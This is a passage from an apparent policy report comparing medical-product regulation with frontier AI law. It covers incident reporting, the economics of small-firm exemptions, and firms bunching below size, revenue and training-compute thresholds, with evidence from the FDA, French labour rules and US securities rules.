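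The lists went into an internal FDA file instead of MAUDE, the public database that doctors and researchers search for device problems. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal file since 2016.

In 2016, for example, the FDA's public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while its internal file received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA knew about the rest, but nobody outside the agency could use them to question its judgement that the problems were familiar and under control.

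The FDA ended the programme in mid-2019 and published the old reports, which covered about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal surgery from class I to class II, which let it impose special controls.

The FDA had already started a replacement in August 2018, the voluntary malfunction summary reporting programme, which lets makers of eligible devices combine similar malfunctions in one quarterly report. Each report goes into the public database with the number of events it covers. Manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries individually, and new types of device generally don't qualify for the programme for their first two years. Anyone who counts database entries instead of the events they cover will still underestimate how often a device fails.

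### Under-reporting

Even with strict deadlines, reporting is incomplete. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office reported that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Doctors may not recognise that a product caused the harm, and reporting takes time.

Companies also often file reports late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million device reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed about 71% of them within 30 days and about 9% after more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

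To make reporting less risky for companies, American medical law states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm. New York's section on AI incident reports has no such clause. An AI developer is also less likely than a drug company to hear about some incidents, because if it has published a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do.

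### Summary reports for AI incidents

Summary reporting works best for problems that are frequent and well understood. If a type of device normally produces 10,000 reports a year, a rise to 10,500 would almost never happen by chance, so a quarterly count can reveal a change without a separate file on every event. Critical safety incidents in AI should be far rarer. If a regulator normally received two reports a year, it would still get four or more by chance about one year in seven, assuming the incidents were independent. The regulator would have to learn from the details of each case, which a summary leaves out.

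It is also unclear how to count AI incidents. An individual drug report concerns one patient and includes the outcome, the dose and the patient's age. New York's AI form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If one criminal used a model to break into 200 companies, one developer might report a single incident and another might report 200.

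Lighter reporting could still suit minor, common events, such as blocked attempts to get instructions for a weapon. A developer could send quarterly counts and file a separate report on anything new or serious. The EU's device regulation requires manufacturers to watch the trend in known side effects and report a significant increase. An AI regulator could add a similar safeguard by agreeing on a normal count with each developer and requiring a full report when the number rises well above it.

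Like the FDA's abandoned programme, the state AI laws keep individual incident reports from the public, in their case by exempting them from public records laws. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker. But the public will see only anonymised totals. California's first are due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's follow a year later. The FDA, by contrast, can publish individual device reports after removing trade secrets and patients' details. An AI regulator could do the same after removing security details, perhaps after a delay, so that outsiders could check whether a supposedly familiar problem was getting worse.

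## Economic theory of exemptions for small firms

Economists usually judge an exemption by whether it raises a rule's net benefit, which is the harm the rule prevents minus all its costs. Keeping small firms in business isn't a goal in itself. Exempting small firms can raise net benefit if compliance costs are largely fixed and the harm a firm can do grows with its sales. The second condition is a reasonable assumption for many medical products, but it often fails for the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws address.

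### When an exemption raises net benefit

*Does Size Matter?*, by the law professor Bradford, sets out a simple model in which part of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed and the rest grows with the company's size. The benefit of the rule also grows with size, because a factory that produces nothing creates no pollution for the rule to prevent.

If both relationships are straight lines, the rule costs more than it is worth for any firm smaller than

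F / (b − c)

where F is the fixed cost, b is the value of the harm prevented per unit of size, and c is the variable cost per unit of size.

Suppose compliance costs every firm $5 million a year, regardless of its sales, and prevents harm worth 2 cents per dollar of sales. The break-even point is $5 million divided by 0.02, or $250 million in sales. A firm with $100 million in sales would spend $5 million to prevent $2 million of harm, while a firm with $1 billion in sales would prevent $20 million of harm for the same amount. If compliance also cost half a cent per dollar of sales, the break-even point would rise to about $333 million.

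An exemption also has costs, which Bradford (2004) describes in a companion article. The regulator has to define who qualifies and enforce the limit, other people may need to know which firms are exempt, and some firms will rearrange their business to qualify. If these costs came to $1 million a year for each exempt firm, the exemption would be worthwhile only for firms with sales below $200 million. If they exceeded $5 million, it would never be worthwhile.

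Bradford also doesn't think a rule is inefficient just because small firms can't afford it. Suppose each of five firms would have to spend 100 to prevent harm worth 90, so that compliance would cost more than the harm it prevented. If they could merge for 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350 and prevent harm worth 450, society would gain 50 by applying the rule and letting them merge. Small firms can sometimes get the same saving without merging, by hiring an outside specialist who spreads the fixed cost over many clients. In the earlier example, a shared service that cut the cost of compliance from $5 million to $2 million would lower the break-even point from $250 million to $100 million.

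Measured compliance costs don't fall steadily as firms get larger. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates that American firms spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bills on complying with government rules from 2002 to 2014, and that medium-sized firms spent the highest share. According to Fortune's account of the research (2024), firms with around 500 employees spend about 47% more per employee than small firms and 18% more than large ones. These figures imply that large firms spend about a quarter more per employee than small ones, the opposite of what fixed costs alone would produce. But many small firms are already exempt from some of the rules. Bradford warns that such comparisons can compare the cost of a full rule with that of a diluted one, so they don't show that a rule that applied to every firm would be cheap for small firms.

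### Output on both sides of a threshold

Bradford's formula treats a firm's size as given. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, built an earlier model of lighter rules for small firms. In their model, firms differ in size because good managers are scarce. The regulator taxes harmful activity, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Brock and Evans find that tiered rules can make someone better off without making anyone worse off if compliance costs large firms less relative to their size.

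Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that Brock and Evans assume the regulator can observe each firm's productivity. In practice a regulator can see a firm's sales but not the quality of its managers, so Kaplow assumes that the regulator sees only output. In the model, each unit of output causes the same amount of harm, which compliance reduces but does not eliminate. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and only firms whose output exceeds a threshold have to comply.

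Firms then respond in one of three ways. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply, as they would if there were no exemption. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly the threshold amount. The least efficient firms produce less than that and operate as if the rule didn't exist.

The threshold distorts output in both directions. Some firms at the threshold would produce more if the rule applied to everybody, but they cut back to stay exempt. Others would produce less or close. Many of the smallest firms also survive only because of the exemption.

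When a firm shrinks to qualify for an exemption, total harm can rise or fall. Suppose each dollar of sales causes 5 cents of harm without the rule and 3 cents with it. A firm that shrinks from $520 million in regulated sales to $500 million in exempt sales raises its harm from $15.6 million to $25 million. If the rule cuts harm only to 4.9 cents per dollar, the same move lowers the firm's harm from about $25.5 million to $25 million.

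Kaplow also finds that exempting no firms may be best, however expensive compliance is. Suppose a small firm adds $1 million a year to the economy and does $3 million of harm. A rule that cost $5 million to comply with would close the firm and leave society $2 million better off, while an exemption would keep it open. Bradford says Brock and Evans recognised this problem too, and quotes their warning that tiering "preserves inefficient small businesses".

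A government could do without a size threshold if it taxed exempt and regulated output at separate rates, each equal to the harm that output causes. In Kaplow's model, firms could then decide whether to comply, and they would choose correctly. To set such a tax, an AI regulator would have to know the expected harm from each unit of a developer's output. If it knew that, it would have little need to use revenue or compute as a proxy for harm.

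### The incentive to stay small

In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska find that tiering can increase the net benefit of regulation but can also discourage small firms from growing. How strongly it discourages growth depends on a firm's profit margin as well as the cost of the duty.

Suppose a duty costing $5 million a year starts at $500 million in revenue, where California's heavier tier begins, and a firm keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. Just below the threshold it earns $100 million. At $510 million in revenue it would earn $102 million before the duty but only $97 million after it. Crossing the threshold raises the firm's profit only if its revenue passes $525 million. The range of revenue in which it earns less than it would just below the threshold is $25 million wide, which is the cost of the duty divided by the profit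 margin. At a 10% margin the range would be $50 million wide.

A legislature can shrink the gap by phasing in the duty. If the cost rose in five steps of $1 million, at $500 million, $525 million, $550 million, $575 million and $600 million, each step would create a gap of only $5 million. The five gaps add up to the original $25 million, but no firm would gain by giving up more than $5 million of revenue to avoid a step. If the cost instead rose smoothly from zero at $500 million to $5 million at $600 million, each extra dollar of revenue would add 20 cents of profit and 5 cents of compliance cost, so the firm would always gain by growing. The phase-in has to cover more than $25 million of revenue, because over a shorter range the cost would rise faster than the profit.

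Safety duties are hard to divide this finely, since a developer can't usefully commission a fifth of an audit. A legislature could add the duties one at a time, starting with a published safety framework and requiring an audit at a higher revenue. It could also impose them all at $500 million in revenue and pay part of the compliance cost, with its share falling as revenue rises. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the framework and the annual audit at the same tier.

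The gap matters most for firms that grow slowly. A developer that grows 30% in a year, from $490 million to $637 million, moves past it within that year. The calculation also assumes that the firm wants to maximise this year's profit. A developer whose investors care mainly about growth is unlikely to turn away customers to save $5 million.

### Pierce's case against exemptions

Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998) that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, partly because the law often exempts them. According to Bradford, Pierce thought they would do so even without exemptions.

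Evidence from workplace safety provides some support for this. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021), by law professor Dan Farber, quotes a RAND study that found higher injury and death rates at smaller workplaces. Inspecting thousands of small workplaces is so expensive that agencies concentrate on larger ones. However, RAND suggests that medium-sized firms may be a bigger problem than the smallest firms, where the owner is likely to be on the premises.

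Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits can be less effective against small firms, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 million causes $10 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from it. Economists often give this as a reason to regulate in advance instead of relying on lawsuits, so an exemption for small firms removes regulation where lawsuits are least effective.

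Bradford replies that Pierce's argument justifies lowering the threshold but not abolishing it. If small firms were so careless that compliance prevented 5 cents of harm per dollar of their sales instead of 2 cents, the break-even point would fall from $250 million in sales to $100 million. A firm with $10 million in sales would still spend $5 million to prevent $500,000 of harm. Pierce had argued that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. Bradford answers that the same rule with an exemption might have a larger net benefit.

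After accounting for the costs of drafting and policing exemptions, though, Bradford concludes that only some are efficient. The reply to Pierce also depends on the assumption that the benefit of regulating a firm approaches zero as the firm gets smaller.

### Harm that doesn't grow with sales

Now suppose the harm is a disaster that would cost $10 billion, and compliance cuts its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points at any firm that has trained a sufficiently dangerous model. The expected gain is $10 million a year for each such firm, whatever its sales, while compliance still costs $5 million.

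| Annual sales | Net gain if the rule prevents 2 cents of harm per dollar of sales | Net gain if the rule makes the disaster less likely |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$4.8 million | $5 million |
| $100 million | −$3 million | $5 million |
| $250 million | $0 | $5 million |
| $1 billion | $15 million | $5 million |

The case for exempting small firms fails here because the rule has the same benefit at the smallest firm as at the largest. If compliance cut the probability of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be $1 million, and reducing that risk wouldn't justify the rule for a firm of any size.

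Many rules would have some benefits that grow with a firm's size and some that don't. If D is the part of the benefit that doesn't depend on size, the break-even point becomes (F − D) / (b − c). With b − c at the original 2 cents per dollar, a D of $2 million lowers the break-even point from $250 million to $150 million. A D of $10 million lowers it to −$250 million, which is below any firm's sales, so no firm should be exempt.

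A developer with $10 million in sales might be unable to pay $5 million for compliance and have to close. If it added $3 million a year to the economy, society would lose that amount but avoid at least $10 million a year in expected harm. The government could pay the $5 million to keep the firm open, and society would still be better off. Medicine's fee waivers follow the same logic on a much smaller scale.

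The number of exempt firms also matters. If ten small developers each carry an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, exempting them all costs society $100 million a year in expected harm and saves $50 million in compliance costs. In Kaplow's model, an exemption attracts harmful activity to the firms that have it, so the number of exempt firms could grow.

### Medical products and AI models

When a medical product causes harm, it usually harms only the people who use it. If a fault in a pacemaker injures one patient in 1,000, a company that has supplied 1,000 patients can expect one injury, and one that has supplied 100,000 can expect 100. Bradford's condition fits this kind of harm well.

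Sales are a poor measure of how many people a medical product could hurt. A drug with $250 million in annual sales might treat 100 patients at $2.5 million each, or 2.5 million patients at $100 each. Bradford recommends measuring size by whatever increases the rule's benefit, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or emissions for a pollution limit. For most medical harm, that would be the number of patients or units. American law already uses these counts for custom and humanitarian devices.

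A single tester or thief could cause a catastrophe with an AI model before its developer had sold anything. The developer's revenue is a poor guide to how many people could die, so Bradford's condition fits such cases badly.

A contaminated batch of medicine can kill many people even if a small pharmacy made it. The number of doses limits the harm, but a company with modest revenue can make many cheap doses. A threshold based on revenue could therefore exempt a dangerous drug maker too.

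Some AI risk, however, grows with the size of the developer. More users mean more chances that one of them has bad intentions. Suppose compliance cuts the probability of the $10 billion disaster by an extra 0.01 percentage points for every million users. Each million users would then add $1 million to the annual benefit, and a $5 million duty would break even at 5 million users. More ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, should also increase with use.

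This supports a threshold based on users more than one based on revenue. A small developer that publishes its model's weights might have millions of users and almost no income. A threshold based on users would still miss theft and loss of control, which can happen when a model has no outside users.

### The missing numbers

These results depend most on how much a safety duty reduces the probability of a disaster and how large the disaster would be, and economists can't derive either number from a model. A drug regulator can compare injury rates in trials and among patients, but an AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage. For a disaster of that size, cutting the annual probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million a year, so a duty that costs $5 million a year would have to cut it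 by half a percentage point to break even.

The arithmetic also cannot settle how much weight to give an extreme event. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10 million, although many people would pay more to avoid the first. Bradford lets readers weigh costs and benefits as they see fit, but a legislature's choice of weights could move the threshold or remove it.

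Kaplow also sets aside competition policy and the difficulty small firms have in raising money, both of which might justify favouring them. A new AI developer may be worth far more to society than it earns in profit if it forces larger rivals to lower their prices or invents a safer way to train models. That is a reason to help it stay in business, but not necessarily to exempt its model from testing.

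## How firms behave near a regulatory threshold

Many more French firms have 49 employees than 50, because a set of labour duties starts at 50. Some small American companies have held down the market value of their shares to avoid an audit. AI developers could similarly keep their revenue or training compute below a threshold, though they grow so fast that fewer may find it worthwhile.

### How a bunching study works

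Without a rule that starts at a certain size, the number of firms would normally change smoothly with size. Economists call an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold "bunching". To measure it, they estimate how many firms would have been there without the rule. They can fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes further from the threshold, or use data from years when the rule wasn't in force.

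Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, fitted a curve around a US threshold of $75 million in public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies at or above the threshold to have an outside auditor vouch for their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate.

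Dharmapala counted companies in steps of $1 million of float and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out companies between $66 million and $83 million. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, counting each company once per year. The actual number was 151 higher, or about 13%.

The simplest version of the method assumes that those 151 extra observations came from just above the threshold. The curve predicted about 125 observations for every $1 million of float, so the extra ones would have filled roughly the next $1.2 million. The marginal company would therefore have had a float of $76.2 million if it hadn't shrunk, and what it gives up by shrinking equals the cost of crossing the threshold and complying.

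This last step is the weakest, because researchers seldom know what shrinking costs. If each dollar of lost float costs the company 5 cents, the rule costs it $60,000, but at 50 cents the rule costs it $600,000. *The Costs of Firm Growth* therefore treats more bunching as a sign of a heavier burden only when the cost of adjusting is held fixed. Dharmapala likewise warns that a lack of bunching could mean that a rule costs little or that avoiding it costs a lot.

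Dharmapala still doubts that the audit rule is as burdensome as critics claim, because other research suggests that companies can manage their float without prohibitive cost. The bunching also almost disappeared after 2009, even though Congress made the exemption for smaller companies permanent in 2010. Complying may have become cheaper by then.

### What France's labour rules and US disclosure rules cost

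At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council (a body that represents staff) with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also had to create a health and safety committee and report its employment contracts to the government every month, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effects using tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

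The method uses data on larger firms as well as those that cluster just below the threshold. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. In France, the line drops at 50 employees and stays lower beyond that point, which suggests that firms well above the threshold also employ fewer people than they otherwise would.

Garicano and colleagues estimate from the drop and the bunching that the duties cost manufacturers the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. A firm that would do equally well by staying at 49 employees or by complying would have about 59 employees if it complied, and more productive firms do better by growing.

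The paper estimates the total loss at 3.4% of France's GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the duties. Much of the larger figure comes from unemployment, not from firms that stay at 49 employees. Both figures depend heavily on the paper's model of the economy and leave out wider benefits, such as public healthcare savings from fewer accidents.

In the United States, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found companies bunching just below three thresholds of public float. Companies below $25 million could publish shorter disclosures until 2008, and those below $75 million avoided the audit of internal controls. Since 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million have had some relief from both the disclosure and audit requirements. According to a 2022 draft by Ewens and colleagues, they collected floats from annual reports for 1994 to 2018 and compared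 the years when each threshold applied with years when it didn't. They found no bunching at three other values where no rule started.

Ewens and colleagues took their estimate of what it costs a company to shrink its float from earlier research on the cost of carrying too much debt. In the published version, each set of rules costs companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value, or $1.2 million to $1.8 million for a company worth $100 million. The draft expresses such costs as the present value of costs over all future years, so they are not annual costs.

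These estimates also measure the company's costs minus any benefits to it, such as cheaper finance because investors trust its accounts more. They exclude benefits to anyone else, so a large estimate doesn't show that a rule is bad.

### Real changes and changes in what firms report

A firm can stay below a threshold by doing less or by making itself look smaller. If it does less, society loses some output or investment. Merely looking smaller reduces output little, but it exempts a firm that the legislature meant to cover.

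*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) reports both responses to the $75 million threshold. A 2008 draft uses 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth $150 million or less to compare exempt companies with companies that had already crossed the threshold, before and after the exemption. The second group had little reason to shrink, because until December 2005 a company could leave the heavier tier only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years.

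The exemption made a company 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below a float of $75 million the following year. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of their total assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They also became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, which lowers the share price.

Other responses changed only the measured float. Regulators measure a company's float on one day, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, the share of bad news among exempt companies' good and bad announcements was 29 percentage points higher, though the sample was only 175 company-quarters. Exempt companies were also slightly less likely to report a rise in earnings that quarter, and their earnings then rose more than usual in the next.

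Ewens and colleagues' draft also finds higher payouts and more bad news in the second quarter, but no fall in investment. In their data, companies replaced shares with debt and otherwise operated as before. Ewens and colleagues compared companies just above and just below each threshold, while Gao and colleagues studied a much wider range of sizes, which may explain the difference. The evidence that companies managed their float is therefore stronger than the evidence that they invested less.

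The least costly way for a company to stay below a float threshold may be to classify more of its shares as held by insiders, since float excludes those shares. Companies have some discretion over who counts as an insider. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study of 716 companies in which those likely to face higher audit costs classified more shares as insider-held and so reported a smaller float.

In France, at least some firms near the 50-employee threshold limited their staff rather than misreporting it. Employees of firms just below the threshold worked about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650, and those firms also invested more per worker. Garicano and colleagues doubt that many firms lied about their staff numbers, since the state had roughly one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. But the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees is less clear in payroll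 records than in tax records, which could reflect some misreporting or the different ways the two sources count staff.

Some French business groups also appear to have split their business among subsidiaries to avoid the duties. When Garicano and colleagues counted each group's subsidiaries as one firm, the drop at 50 employees became smaller. Splitting can't explain the whole pattern, because firms that belong to no group also bunch just below 50.

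### Dividing a disease to fit the orphan-drug limit

A drug company can get under the orphan-drug limit of 200,000 U.S. patients by defining a disease more narrowly. Lung cancer as a whole is too common to qualify, but lung cancer with a particular rare mutation is well below the limit. In 2016 the surgeon Marty Makary, who later became FDA commissioner, and several colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Clinical Oncology* that companies were gaming the Orphan Drug Act. They said a company could win approval for a narrow group of patients and then profit from much wider use.

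The FDA's rules don't let a company choose a subgroup of patients just because it is small. Under regulations the agency revised in 2013, some property of the drug, such as its toxicity or how it works, must make it inappropriate for everyone else with the disease. A drug that blocks a mutated protein can pass this test because patients without the mutation don't have that protein. A drug that would help both mild and severe cases can't qualify by naming only the severe ones.

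In 2018 the FDA closed another route to orphan status by generally refusing it to drugs for children with a disease that is common in adults. The status could have excused a company from studying its drug in children, even though the incentive was meant to encourage such studies.

How strictly the FDA applies these rules is less certain. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that FDA reviewers did not consistently record or evaluate background information when deciding on orphan status. That finding doesn't show that companies had divided diseases artificially.

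A bunching study would probably miss much of this behaviour. A company that divides a common disease may end up with a group of 20,000 patients, so its drug wouldn't add to a cluster just below the 200,000 limit. A rise in narrowly defined approvals is also ambiguous, because better genetic tests give scientists good reasons to divide diseases.

The FDA's approach could still be useful for AI, since it depends on whether a division reflects how the product works. A comparable rule for training compute would treat two training runs as one if the second started from the model the first produced.

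### Routes around the AI thresholds

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will keep their training runs just below 10^26 operations, or organise their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Neither it nor *More on SB 53*, a critical blog post from before the bill passed, names a company that has done either. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so the argument that AI developers will try to stay below its thresholds is based on the wording of the law and on experience in other industries.

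| Route | What limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the firm | Affiliate rules combine the revenue of firms under common control | Paying an independent laboratory to train the model |
| Delaying revenue | The FRONTIER Act's 36-month count | Moving sales into the next calendar year under SB 53 |
| Stopping a training run short | Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total | A smaller run with less training afterwards |
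| Building on another firm's model | The EU's one-third rule for modifications | Large modifications under SB 53 |

The affiliate rules cover subsidiaries, but *More on SB 53* points out that a size threshold can favour large buyers that outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. Developer A, from the earlier examples, could pay B to train a model. B, with its $60 million in revenue, would stay in California's basic tier as long as A didn't control it.

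California's affiliate rule combines affiliates' revenue but not their training compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has itself used more than 10^26, the threshold for a frontier developer. A court might well treat the two as one developer. The legislature could remove the doubt by applying the affiliate rule to compute as well.

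Delaying revenue is a better way to stay below a threshold when the law measures revenue over a short, fixed period. A frontier developer that expects $510 million in revenue this year could start a $20 million contract in January instead of December. That would reduce this year's revenue to $490 million and keep the developer out of California's heavier tier for another year. Under the FRONTIER Act's rolling count, the same delay would postpone a change of tier by about a month at most.

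But a long look-back also makes it slow to get back out from under the rules, as the old US rule did for companies in the heavier audit tier. This gives a developer that hasn't yet crossed the threshold more reason to stay below it.

Developers can legally stop a training run short of the threshold, and how much compute they give up depends on their plans. A developer that wanted to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total would give up only 9% of them to stay at the 10^26 threshold, while one that wanted 3 × 10^26 would give up two thirds. Later training also counts toward the threshold, so a developer that does 20% of its training after the main run would have to end that run at 8 × 10^25. Starting a larger run and then stopping early wouldn't avoid SB 53, because the law applies to a developer that intends to pass 10^26.

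*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as harder to manipulate than alternatives such as the size of the training dataset. It also cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. A developer could improve a model without raising its training compute by investing in better training data or letting the finished model work longer on each answer. But developers have commercial reasons to do both, so a powerful model just below 10^26 operations isn't proof that its developer was avoiding the threshold.

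*More on SB 53* predicts that most large companies outside the AI industry will license another firm's model and customise it, mainly because that is much cheaper than training their own. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered some of these companies. According to *Legal Considerations*, its final version included fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

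SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes another developer's model stays outside the law unless its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. This gap matters more when the original developer is beyond the regulator's reach, or when the modification gives the model new dangerous abilities. It is less of a concern if the original developer has already assessed its model and remains subject to the law.

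### Why fast-growing developers may bunch less

In France, staying at 49 employees to avoid regulation stops being worthwhile for a firm that would have about 59 if it complied, or 20% more. A firm that grows 5% a year takes almost four years to grow 20%, while one that triples every year takes two months. If AI developers faced a similar range around a revenue threshold, most would pass through it before they had much reason to limit their growth, and staying below it for a year would mean giving up most of that growth.

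The model in Ewens and colleagues' draft likewise implies that companies stop holding their size below the threshold once they would otherwise be so far above it that holding back costs more than complying. Companies in the model reconsider this choice each year. Most of the companies in the draft's data stayed below the threshold for only a few years.

Even if some AI developers held back to stay below a threshold, a bunching study would have difficulty detecting it. Garicano and colleagues studied about 200,000 manufacturing firms, while Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53. If a smooth curve predicted one developer just below $500 million in revenue, there would be two or more about a quarter of the time by chance alone. The absence of visible bunching would therefore be weak evidence that developers were not holding back. A regulator would learn more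 from a developer's internal records of why it delayed a contract or ended a training run.

Training compute could produce more bunching than revenue does, because a developer can plan the size of a training run quite precisely. American companies bunch only loosely around the float thresholds because they can't fully control their share prices. A developer also decides how much compute to use for each new model. Even a large frontier developer owes California a transparency report only for its frontier models, so it could avoid a report on a particular model by keeping its training compute just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Researchers could look for bunching among models instead of firms, which would give them more observations, but they would need developers to disclose how much compute each model used.

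## Statistical studies of drug and device firms under heavier and lighter rules

Bunching shows how firms avoid a heavier rule, but not whether a lighter one causes harm. Studies of drug and device companies address that question more directly because they compare research, delays and injuries under stricter and looser rules. They give fairly good evidence that strict rules burden small companies most. The evidence on safety is weaker. Lighter rules seem to have caused no harm with some old, low-risk devices, but may have caused some with riskier ones.

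### Small drug companies under the FDA's rules

After Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, American companies introduced fewer new drugs. The rules might have caused this, or scientists might have run out of easy discoveries. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing the American decline with trends in British research productivity. A shortage of good ideas should have hurt companies in both countries, so Thomas attributed the extra American decline to the FDA.

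Thomas wrote that smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies apparently benefited, because weaker competition raised their sales. A rule that applies to every firm can therefore help some of them if it hurts their rivals more.

Thomas measured firm size by research spending, which is close to the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI. Britain also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s, so the comparison measures the effect of the FDA's stricter rules rather than the effect of drug regulation as a whole.

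Startups with little or no revenue now do most new drug development, according to *No Contest*, the think tank FREOPP's review of 428 FDA approvals and the finances of more than 4,000 companies. The burden that Thomas found evidently didn't shut small firms out permanently. But the successful startups are the ones that found investors to pay for their trials, and a review of approvals leaves out the drugs that other firms gave up on.

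### Delays for the first device of a type

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) used three decades of FDA approvals to compare the first high-risk device of each type with those that followed. Devices of the same type share a product code, the FDA's three-letter label for close substitutes. Drug-coated heart stents have one code and fetal pulse monitors another (Stern, *The Regulation of Medical AI*, 2022).

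The first device spent 34% longer in review than the next company's, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The delay also equals 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which implies only three or four years without a competitor.

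Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, which gives little support to the idea that reviewers need longer because a first device is harder to understand. Approval times fell once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, by about 40% according to an earlier conference version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*. Much of the burden seems to have come from companies and reviewers not knowing what evidence would be enough.

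Small firms were less likely to go first in devices than in drugs. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that they made up 7 to 17% of device pioneers, compared with 36 to 55% of drug pioneers. The delay may explain part of the gap, because companies with little cash can least afford seven more months without sales. In drugs, earlier research had found that the first company gets through review faster than its followers. Small device firms may also have other reasons to let someone else go first, such as the cost of teaching doctors a new procedure.

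The EU's stricter device rules of 2017 may have a similar effect. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry*, a Czech study from 2021, suggests that they could discourage small companies from developing new devices while encouraging large ones.

Stern's result on guidelines suggests a way for AI law to help small developers without exempting them. They would probably gain the most if a regulator published standard tests and an example of an acceptable safety framework before the duties began.

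### Moving devices to a lighter class

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when the FDA relaxes its review. The data cover 12 types of device that the agency moved from class III to class II, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and 56 that it moved from class II to class I, such as ventilator tubing. Moving a device to class II replaces premarket approval with 510(k) clearance, and moving it to class I generally removes the need for clearance. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, the respondents, mostly early-stage companies, put the average cost at $75 million for the premarket approval route and $24 million for the 510(k) route.

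Patents and injury reports for many devices were rising anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would mislead. Rogers instead compared each type with others whose class didn't change at the time. One comparison group had similar numbers beforehand, another consisted of devices that treated similar conditions, and a third consisted of types for which the FDA relaxed the rules only later. If patents for contact lenses rose by 20 a year and patents for the comparison types rose by eight, the estimated effect of the class change would be an increase of 12 a year.

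The table gives estimates from Rogers's preferred comparison, which uses types with similar numbers beforehand. All figures are per device type per year.

| Outcome | Before a move from III to II | Effect of the move | Before a move from II to I | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| Companies new to patenting that type | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
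| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (could be chance) | 0.21 | −0.4 (could be chance) |

Before a device type moved from class III to class II, companies applying to the FDA for the first time sought permission for a device of that type about once every 14 years. Afterwards, they did so about once every two years. Companies with the least experience of FDA delays increased their applications by roughly 850%, from a low base, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%. Among listed companies, the smallest third by assets increased their patenting the most.

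With these changes, the FDA relaxed the rules for every company that made the device, regardless of size. Small and inexperienced firms gained most because the old rules had held them back more than other firms.

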